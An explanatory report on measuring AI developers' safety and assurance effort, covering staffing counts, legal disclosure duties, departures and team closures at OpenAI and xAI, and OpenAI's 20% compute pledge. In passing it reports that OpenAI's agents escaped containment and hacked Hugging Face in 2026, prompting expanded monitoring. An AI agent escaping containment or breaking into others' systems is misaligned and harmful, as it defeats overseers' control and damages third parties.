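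Casar's question about the logs is about staffing, but a headcount would not answer it. Anthropic had several teams running evaluations, yet it may have had nobody responsible for checking that the environments were sealed. Moving even one product engineer to that job would have added assurance work in the strict sense.

The amount of work added also depends on how long the reassignment lasts. If the engineers return to their old teams after three months, Anthropic will have put 37.5 person-years into the effort, compared with 150 every year if they stay. A count taken in September would record the same 150 people in either case. Because these were product engineers, moving them didn't necessarily reduce the number of people making models more capable. The ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would therefore rise by less than if Anthropic had moved the same number of capabilities researchers.

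### Legal duties

Governments have begun to require developers to document how they manage severe risks. The closest thing to a staffing rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

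Under Measure 8.2 of that chapter, a signatory's management must oversee whether the people responsible for managing systemic risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. Measure 8.1 covers how responsibilities are allocated, including responsibility for assurance, which here means giving the supervisory board or another independent body confidence that the company's risk processes are adequate. The heads of internal audit are the obvious choice for this role.

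The code sets no minimum number or ratio of staff. A company with five auditors and a company with fifty could both claim their resources were appropriate, and an official would have to judge each claim against the models the company was releasing. But the code does require someone to consider whether resources are appropriate, and like the Three Lines Model, it separates assurance from the ownership of risk.

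California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance practices ensure that staff follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. None of these duties requires a developer to employ a particular number of people or to publish how many it employs.

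The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. A developer could have met this requirement by naming one executive with no staff. The state later rewrote much of the law to resemble California's.

| Rule | Duty closest to staffing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Management oversees whether risk staff have appropriate resources | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary of the framework |
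| California's SB 53 | Describe internal governance practices and the use of third parties | The public, with redactions; the state for summaries on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | The public, with redactions; state officials |

A regulator can learn more than the public. The European Commission can request information that it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, so it could ask a developer how many people evaluated its last model and how many of them had helped to build it. The public may never learn the answer, because companies will usually call such details confidential. Regulators could publish industry-wide totals without naming companies, which would help to show whether assurance was growing, but not which company lagged behind.

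The legal documents don't always match the voluntary ones. In its February report, Anthropic said that where laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, it handles those requirements in separate compliance frameworks. On its Transparency Hub, a page about how it meets its commitments, it lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. An analyst estimating staff from these duties has to read both documents but shouldn't add up the staff each one implies, because the same evaluators may do the work for both.

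The laws seem to have led developers to publish more. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but found that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Lawyers and compliance staff must draft each additional document, update it and answer questions about it, so a developer could double its compliance department without doing more testing. Anyone who counts compliance staff as assurance staff will then see rapid growth in the years when new laws take effect, and should check whether the number of evaluators also grew.

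### Share offerings

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business in detail, and investors can sue over false statements, so its employee totals are more trustworthy than figures in the press. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Z.ai had roughly 880 employees in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them in research and development, and MiniMax had 385 in September 2025, with a similar proportion in research.

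Z.ai's survey answer reported "10+" technical safety staff but no total to compare them with. Its prospectus reports about 650 people in research and development, which puts the safety share at a minimum of 1.5%. The two figures are about a year apart, and the minimum would be lower if Z.ai's research staff grew in the meantime. The share can't fairly be compared with Glass.ai's 6% for Anthropic because it uses a narrower count of safety staff and a smaller denominator.

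Offering documents help less with the numerator, the number of safety staff. Companies usually divide their employees by business function, such as research, sales and administration, so safety staff are not listed separately, as is also the case with the categories used for job advertisements. Readers can track total research staff across annual reports, but a developer that moved half its evaluators to training new models would still report the same number of researchers.

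American rules give companies more discretion over what they disclose. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe their "human capital resources", including the number of employees, where this is material to understanding the business. A filing by Anthropic or OpenAI could meet that requirement with a total headcount and some remarks about recruitment. For SpaceX, which owns xAI, a total would be even less useful, because it would combine AI researchers with the people who build rockets.

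Investors might still obtain better figures by asking for them. A developer whose model causes a serious accident could face lawsuits, lose customers or have to stop selling the model, so the number of people who check its models is arguably material. Companies could object, much as Anthropic did to Olson's count, that a headcount would mislead investors about the quality of the checks. They could address that concern by publishing a better measure alongside the headcount, so it would be a weak reason to publish neither.

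### A precedent from content moderation

Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish figures on the people who moderate their content. The platforms must break these figures down by official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications and training.

The first reports, in autumn 2023, included staffing numbers that companies had seldom disclosed. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. X had dismissed much of its workforce after Musk bought it, and the comparison gave officials a reason to ask whether it had enough moderators left.

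In its breakdown by language, X listed all 2,294 people under English, but only 81 under German, 52 under French and 2 under Italian. The total alone would not have shown that so few could read posts in Italian, which has tens of millions of speakers in the EU. A developer's total number of evaluators could hide a similar gap. For example, a company might have a hundred people testing its models and only one who knows enough biology to tell whether an answer would help somebody make a weapon.

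The totals were hard to compare. A moderator who works in German and Dutch can appear under both languages, so adding up the rows can overstate the workforce. English-speaking moderators may spend much of their time on posts from outside the EU. A video takes longer to review than a short text post, so YouTube would need more moderators than X even if both had equally high standards and the same number of items to check. Platforms also differ in how much they leave to automated filters and in how they count contractors who work for several clients.

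Suppose platform A has 2,000 moderators who each review 100 items a day, while platform B has 6,000 who each review 50 because its items are longer. B has three times the staff but reviews only 1.5 times as many items. If users report four times as many items on B, a larger share of its reports will go without human review. A regulator would need to know the workload as well as the headcount to tell which platform was better staffed. The same is true when comparing an AI developer with rivals that release fewer models.

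A mandatory count can also distort staffing. A company that expects criticism for having too few moderators can relabel customer-support staff or hire cheap, poorly trained reviewers. The Digital Services Act partly guards against this by requiring platforms to report their moderators' qualifications and the error rates of automated moderation. Independent auditors must examine very large platforms' compliance and can ask how a company arrived at a figure, which nobody outside Anthropic could do with its 8%.

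The European Commission adopted common reporting templates in November 2024 because platforms' data were not comparable. Platforms had to start collecting data in the new format in July 2025, nearly two years after the first reports appeared. The earlier figures use each company's own definitions, so a change in a platform's reported staffing between 2023 and 2026 may reflect hiring, dismissals or only the new template.

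## What insiders, departures and reorganisations show

People who have worked at a developer often know which colleagues do safety work, even when job titles don't reveal it. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them remained.

### What Kokotajlo counted

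As Goldman reported it, Kokotajlo's figure covers people working to prevent a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, not those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. It also follows a single group of about 30 people and would miss anyone OpenAI had hired since, so more than 16 people may have been doing this work in August 2024.

Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI since 2022 and was well placed to estimate the 30. He gave the second number four months after leaving the company, though he still had friends doing AGI safety work there. Both numbers were approximate, and small errors matter in a group this size. If the true figures were 28 and 18, the group lost 36% of its members, and if they were 32 and 14, it lost 56%.

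Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Anyone can check that these ten left, and if all of them were among Kokotajlo's 30, they make up a third of that group. Their reasons for leaving are harder to establish. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, but he could not speak for all of them.

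He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI's published safety research would have understated the work of those who stayed.

OpenAI did not reply before the article appeared. A day later a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or give others.

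### Why departures exaggerate a decline

Resignations make news, especially when a well-known researcher explains them in public, and routine hiring doesn't. If a team of 30 loses 14 people and hires 10, it ends up with 26. It has shrunk by 4, or 13%, but someone who follows it through the press will have read that nearly half the team left. The press coverage could be the same in every row of this table:

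| Left | Hired | Team afterwards | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 16 | −47% |
| 14 | 10 | 26 | −13% |
| 14 | 14 | 30 | 0% |
| 14 | 20 | 36 | +20% |

Nobody has published the number of AGI safety researchers OpenAI hired during those months, so it isn't possible to say which row comes closest.

As a safety team grows, more people leave it even if the attrition rate stays the same. At a company where 15% of staff leave each year, a safety team of 40 loses 6 people annually and a team of 100 loses 15, so there would be more than twice as many stories about safety researchers quitting the larger team. To interpret the number of departures, an outsider needs to know the size of the team and how fast people are leaving the rest of the company. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists a safety leader and the ethics chief among OpenAI's recent departures,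 but also the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. If safety and capabilities researchers leave and join at the same rates, the ratio between them stays the same.

Departures are better evidence of lost experience. If everyone on the team of 30 had been there for three years, the 14 leavers would take 42 of its 90 person-years of experience. Hiring 10 newcomers would bring the headcount back to 26 but replace none of that experience. The loss probably matters a good deal in assurance, where it helps to remember how earlier tests went wrong.

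Someone who leaves one developer's safety team may also join another's. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) reports that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, in a job that sounded almost identical to his old one. His move reduced OpenAI's safety staff by one and left the total across frontier developers unchanged.

### OpenAI's closed and reorganised teams

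OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 without having given it all the resources it had promised. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Adding the team's roughly 20 members to the 14 departures Kokotajlo counted would count several people twice and treat others who were still at OpenAI as having left.

A second team, AGI Readiness, worked on the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment.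 The date for Superalignment must be someone's mistake, since Lazzaro had reported its end in May 2024. Members of the teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. If she had taken a product job, OpenAI's total headcount would have been one higher, but no more work would have been done on AGI readiness.

Sworn testimony deserves more trust than an anonymous quotation, because lying carries legal penalties and the other side can cross-examine the witness. But Musk's lawyers chose to call Campbell, and the reports of her testimony contain no headcount. Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, hypothetical questions, including one that assumed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, but his answer is not evidence that it happened.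 The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI had enough safety staff.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team sounds worse for safety staffing than it probably was. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved all seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left. Platformer says the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, and a TechCrunch passage quoted on the blog Ftrain says it communicated the mission to the public and employees. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a repost of the TechCrunch article, describes the team's work by quoting a job advertisement for alignment researchers.

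TechCrunch most likely confused Mission Alignment with OpenAI's separate Alignment team and later corrected the article. OpenAI still named Alignment in its answer to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. An analyst who relied on the repost would have subtracted seven alignment researchers from OpenAI's total, when the right number to subtract was probably close to zero.

Changes to the Preparedness team matter more for assurance because the team assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm. According to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was reported in July 2026 to be leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) placed the change in a long series of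 safety departures and disbanded teams.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved senior employees to existing teams, where they would handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, and treats the matter as disputed.

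In both accounts, different senior people handle different risks, and neither mentions dismissals. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. A central unit could have gone, as the Financial Times reported, while its function survived, as OpenAI said. Either way, the dispute gives an outsider no reason to change an estimate of the number of evaluators. Changing it would require the evaluators' names, so that someone could check a year later whether the same people were still running tests.

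### xAI's two or three

The lowest insider figure for any frontier developer is for xAI. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two sources cited by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Mentat's identical figure for xAI probably comes from this investigation, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

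Siddiqui and colleagues also mention a small group of senior leaders at the company who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving. It isn't clear whether the count of two or three included any of them.

Devin Kim, an engineer, is another person whom a count of the safety team could easily miss. He claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that he led work on research tools for post-training, the later stage of a model's training, and that he also worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after it likened itself to Hitler. The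 re-evaluation was assurance work, but someone sorting staff by job title would have put Kim under capabilities. If his account is right, xAI lost an evaluator that September while its safety team stayed the same size. Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had commented on the suit when Financial Express published its article.

Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. Futurism's *Safety Last* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* both took the remark from The Verge, so all three reports reflect one person's opinion. The former employee was more likely judging how much influence safety had than how many people worked on it, and a headcount of zero would contradict the Post's figure. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution".

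xAI was losing capabilities staff too. By February 2026 six of its 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). They included Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Kyle Kosic, who had overseen infrastructure. These departures alone don't show whether the ratio of safety to capabilities staff rose or fell.

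After a scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people, xAI tried to recruit for its safety team. Growing from three people to nine would still leave the team far smaller than those of its rivals. One of the advertised jobs involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. This work adds protections but does not produce evidence about whether Grok is safe. Months later, the Future of Life Institute still found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

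### Spreading staff out or keeping them together

OpenAI reportedly presented the change to Preparedness as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A company can have sound reasons for spreading safety staff across teams. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes different skills from testing whether it can help grow a virus, and the two groups of specialists may gain little from sharing a manager. Evaluators who work alongside the people training a model also hear about changes sooner and can test the model before colleagues use it widely. Google DeepMind's risk assessment spread to many teams as the work grew, so safety work can expand while becoming more dispersed.

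Critics worry that safety work will lose out when it competes with a release. Leike said when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Campbell testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team did. A separate team with its own authority can report a bad result to the board without first persuading the person responsible for the launch. When one executive runs both research and safety, that person can settle disagreements between the two privately.

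Ba held both responsibilities at xAI. Kim's complaint alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk eventually had to step in. These are untested claims about one manager, but they describe the conflict that worries critics. The Post's reporting supports a more ordinary argument for a recognisable team. Safety staff at the social network X, which had built Grok's image tools into its service, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. xAI's safety team had only two or three people, though, so it is hard to tell how much of this trouble came from the company's structure and how much from the team's size.

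A separate body can also fail if others can bypass it. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports Campbell's testimony that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. A larger board would not have prevented this unless Microsoft had also been required to wait for the board's decision.

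The case for spreading safety staff across teams is strongest for those who build safeguards, since they need to work closely with product engineers, and weaker for those who decide whether the safeguards are good enough. In the dispute over Preparedness, it would be more useful to know whether the leaders for each risk can delay a release than whether OpenAI still calls them a team.

### Who is free to speak

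Unhappy insiders have more reason to talk to the press than contented ones, so insider accounts in the press are gloomier on average than those of a random sample would be. But pressure from employers discourages criticism. Lazzaro notes that OpenAI had made employees sign non-disparagement agreements, and some of the Post's sources asked for anonymity because they feared professional retaliation.

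OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 may make others more cautious. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the incident from outside. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

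Losing three people would barely change an estimate of OpenAI's safety staff. But Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and his departure could disproportionately weaken that kind of assurance work. The researchers also fear that the firings will discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with outside safety groups. If they are right, fewer insider accounts will reach the public, whether or not staffing has improved.

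## Computing power and money promised to safety

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team and promised a large amount of computing power to research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Much safety research consists of experiments on large models, so the share of compute a developer gives to safety can serve as a proxy for its effort. The new team planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods would detect them. It also planned to build an automated alignment researcher that it could scale up with "vast amounts of compute".

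Compute is scarce, and a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve paying customers at the same time. A company that promises compute to safety therefore gives up other uses of it, which makes the promise more credible than a general statement of concern. Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Compute is also easier to measure than staff time, because a company can log which job ran on which chips and for how long, although somebody still has to decide which jobs count as safety.

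Compute is a reasonable proxy for experimental research and automated monitoring, but a poor one for the work of challenging a safety case. A lot of assurance work is reading, arguing and auditing, which need hardly any compute. The six people who spent nearly four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case would add almost nothing to a measure of safety compute. If a developer moved ten engineers from running experiments to internal audit, its safety compute would probably fall while its assurance work increased. Yet one engineer running automated tests can use thousands of chips.

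### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. "Secured to date" limits the promise to compute secured by then, which could include capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which sounds like a fifth of all the company's compute until 2027.

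The limit matters because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. If the total tripled every year, the 2023 stock would be a ninth of the total after two years, and a fifth of that stock would be about 2.2% of the total. By July 2027, when the four years end, that share would be about 0.25%.

Actual growth seems to have been close to that. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1% of 2025 capacity. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the share of actual computing would be smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier.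 This also suggests rapid growth, because OpenAI's compute would have had to grow faster than the world's.

The schedule was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much the schedule matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and tripled that every year, for a four-year total of 4,000 units.

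| Reading of the promise | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute in the period |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 level every year | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 level every year, or the same total delivered late | 20 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading of the promise amounts to 40 times as much as the least generous. Only the most generous reading would have made safety a major user of OpenAI's chips by 2027, and it is the hardest to reconcile with the wording.

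### Whether OpenAI delivered

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year compute pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute had never come close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

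Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement and the agreement of so many sources on the main point make it hard to doubt that the team received much less than it expected.

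Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Whether this fell short of the promise depends on how much compute OpenAI had in total at the time. In the table's units, 1–2% of the 2023 level is one or two units a year, below the five a year that the least generous even schedule requires. If OpenAI's total had already tripled, 1–2% would be three to six units, which might be enough. And if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could show before 2027 that it had broken its promise.

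One piece of contrary evidence comes from a discussion of AI Lab Watch when the site launched, in which a commenter recalled hearing OpenAI employees outside the Superalignment team complain that it had too much compute and they had too little. This is hearsay, but it could be true without contradicting Kahn's sources. For example, if the team's roughly 25 members had 5% of OpenAI's compute while 500 other researchers shared 50%, each member would have twice as much as a colleague elsewhere, but the team would still have only a quarter of the 20% it expected.

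Researchers in other fields have also struggled to get chips at OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers had to apply to executives for compute "credits" and that executives often refused projects unrelated to language models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the article's account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute. If executives were refusing many kinds of requests, their refusal of a safety request is only weak evidence that they had singled out safety.

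In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI about the promise in the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep it, as NDTV reported, and Altman posted about it the next day. By then the promise had changed:

| Statement | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date", over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
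| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured", over several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon maintained in his letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team's work. He was partly right, because OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet". But it also described the superintelligence work as additional to its existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer. If the 20% can go to any safety work, OpenAI could fulfil the promise largely with tests and filters it would have needed anyway.

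The senators had asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the 20% and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI said that it did plan to, so it did not have to give a number.

### A record that would settle the dispute

An auditor could check whether OpenAI kept its promise using three internal documents. An inventory from July 2023, including orders, would show how much compute the company had secured by then. Usage logs by project and chip type would show how much each project had received since. A list of the projects OpenAI counted towards the promise, ideally drawn up before anyone added up the totals, would show whether the company had defined qualifying work too broadly.

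The auditor would also have to convert hours on different chips into a common unit. If an old chip does a third as many calculations per hour as a new one, 3,000 hours on old chips equal 1,000 hours on new ones. Without this conversion, a team confined to the oldest hardware would seem better supplied than it was. Records of refused requests would also help, since low usage could mean that executives had refused a team's requests or that the team had not needed more.

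OpenAI probably has much of this information. In September 2026 it published figures on how much its researchers use its models, which would have been hard to produce without usage logs. It could let an auditor see the records and publish only the resulting share, so competitors would learn little about its chips.

A broader record would cover labour as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how they divide research spending between capital, such as compute, and labour, and how researchers spend their time. They want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. With both kinds of data, an outsider could distinguish a developer that had replaced evaluators with automated tests from one that had cut its evaluations.

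### Monitoring figures from 2026

Two developers have since published percentages for compute used on monitoring. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring required additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the running of a trained model). This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023.

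The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which the most capable models use tools, and all use of the model Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute that is. If the monitored inference made up 10% of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would equal 2% of the total; at 40%, it would equal 8%. In its newsletter that month, *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI wrote that it was investing engineering work, time and computing resources in stronger safeguards, but again gave no share.

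Anthropic's figure is lower, at between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, "depending on the task", according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. That qualification suggests that this is also an overhead on particular kinds of work and not a share of all the company's compute. Even if the two developers calculated their figures in the same way, OpenAI's higher one would not prove that it monitored its models better, because a monitor that uses less compute can still catch more problems.

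The percentages also leave out the people who respond to alerts. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the system raised 100 alerts a day and each took one person the full half-hour, checking them would take 50 hours of work a day, or about six people working eight-hour shifts. That workload could double without any increase in compute if the monitor were badly tuned, and it could stay the same even if better software halved the compute bill.

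### The OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year. One of its core focuses is AI resilience, broadly society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The money also has to cover much else, such as mitigating job losses, which was the focus of Fortune's headline.

A billion dollars is a lot for AI safety research but little compared with OpenAI's other spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* mentions reported plans to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $150 billion a year, so even if the whole billion went to resilience, it would equal less than 1% of one year's compute spending.

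Even a large pledge is weak evidence of how much assurance work OpenAI does internally. Suppose the Foundation gave outside groups $100 million, enough to employ 200 researchers for a year at $500,000 each, including overheads. They might develop better defences against engineered viruses or better ways to test models. But unless OpenAI gave them access, they could not examine an unreleased model or read its internal test results, and they would have no say over a launch. The Foundation could make such grants while OpenAI's own evaluation team shrank. The grants might even help shrink that team if they paid for attractive jobs elsewhere.

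Grants for testing OpenAI's own models would be an exception, since they would pay for assurance work, even though it was done outside the company. The testers would need protection from losing their funding over an unwelcome result. The number of days of testing the grants paid for, and which models were tested, would be more useful for estimating assurance effort than the total amount the Foundation gave away.

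### A third of the budget

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. At the time, safety made up about 2% of published AI research, even under a definition that extended beyond existential risks, according to a Georgetown University study covered in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Paper counts don't measure budgets, but the gap is wide enough that safety's share of spending was probably also well below a third.

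A share of the current budget has a clear advantage over OpenAI's promise because it grows with the company. If the research budget triples, so does the amount for safety. A rule that applied to every developer would also mean no company fell behind its competitors by complying.

The main difficulty is defining safety. Most developers could say, as Anthropic told Mint, that safety runs through all their key teams. A company that spends 10% of its budget on recognised safety research could also count information security, abuse monitoring and training on human feedback, and report a share much closer to a third without changing anyone's work. Some capabilities research may also belong in the total, since researchers arguably have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. If so, people could dispute what counts as safety spending even at a company acting in good faith.

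A budget rule could also fail to fund assurance at all. A developer that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, $8 billion of it on compute, could put a third of its spending toward safety by allocating $3 billion of compute to safety experiments, without hiring any reviewers or auditors. Its safety researchers might not have enough good experiments to use that much compute, while a few million dollars for independent reviewers could improve its safety cases considerably.

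A fixed share also doesn't vary with risk, so a company whose models can do little harm would have to commit the same proportion as one whose models can carry out serious cyberattacks. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional approach for automated AI research. Policymakers would specify which activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. A company would have an incentive to redirect compute and talent only if it crossed a threshold, and it could move them into making such research safer or into spreading existing AI more widely. Moving resources into wider use would slow the risky research without adding any assurance.

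The conditional approach avoids spending on safety before it is needed, but it works only if the company can move resources quickly. A developer can reassign chips within a day, whereas finding and training people who can evaluate a dangerous model takes months. If it waited for the threshold before hiring them, it would have the compute for its safety tests well before it had the staff to interpret the results.

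## How far the estimates agree, and whether assurance keeps pace with capabilities

Figures published since 2024 put OpenAI's safety staff at anywhere from 15 to about 200. They conflict less than they appear to, because the company grew between estimates and the estimates cover people doing different kinds of work.

### Estimates for OpenAI

| Date | Safety staff | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
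| 2022 | 10 | Technical safety researchers | McAleese's estimate, after he doubled it |
| Early 2024 | about 30 | People working on AGI safety | Kokotajlo's account to Goldman |
| August 2024 | about 16 | Those of the 30 who were still there | Kokotajlo's estimate after he had left |
| September 2025 | 15 FTE | Full-time technical safety research | McAleese's estimate from research agendas and publications |
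| March 2026 | about 200 | No definition | Mentat, without a named source |

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also lists ten people working on governance at OpenAI, in a separate table of non-technical organisations. Including them would raise its total for the company from 15 to 25.

Part of the gap is because the estimates are from different dates. OpenAI had 770 employees, probably in late 2023, according to The Information, and about 4,500 by March 2026, so its workforce slightly more than doubled each year. If safety staff had grown at the same pace, Kokotajlo's figure of 16 would have become about 52 by March 2026, and McAleese's figure of 15 about 22. Safety staff may well have grown more slowly than the company, in which case these adjusted figures are too high.

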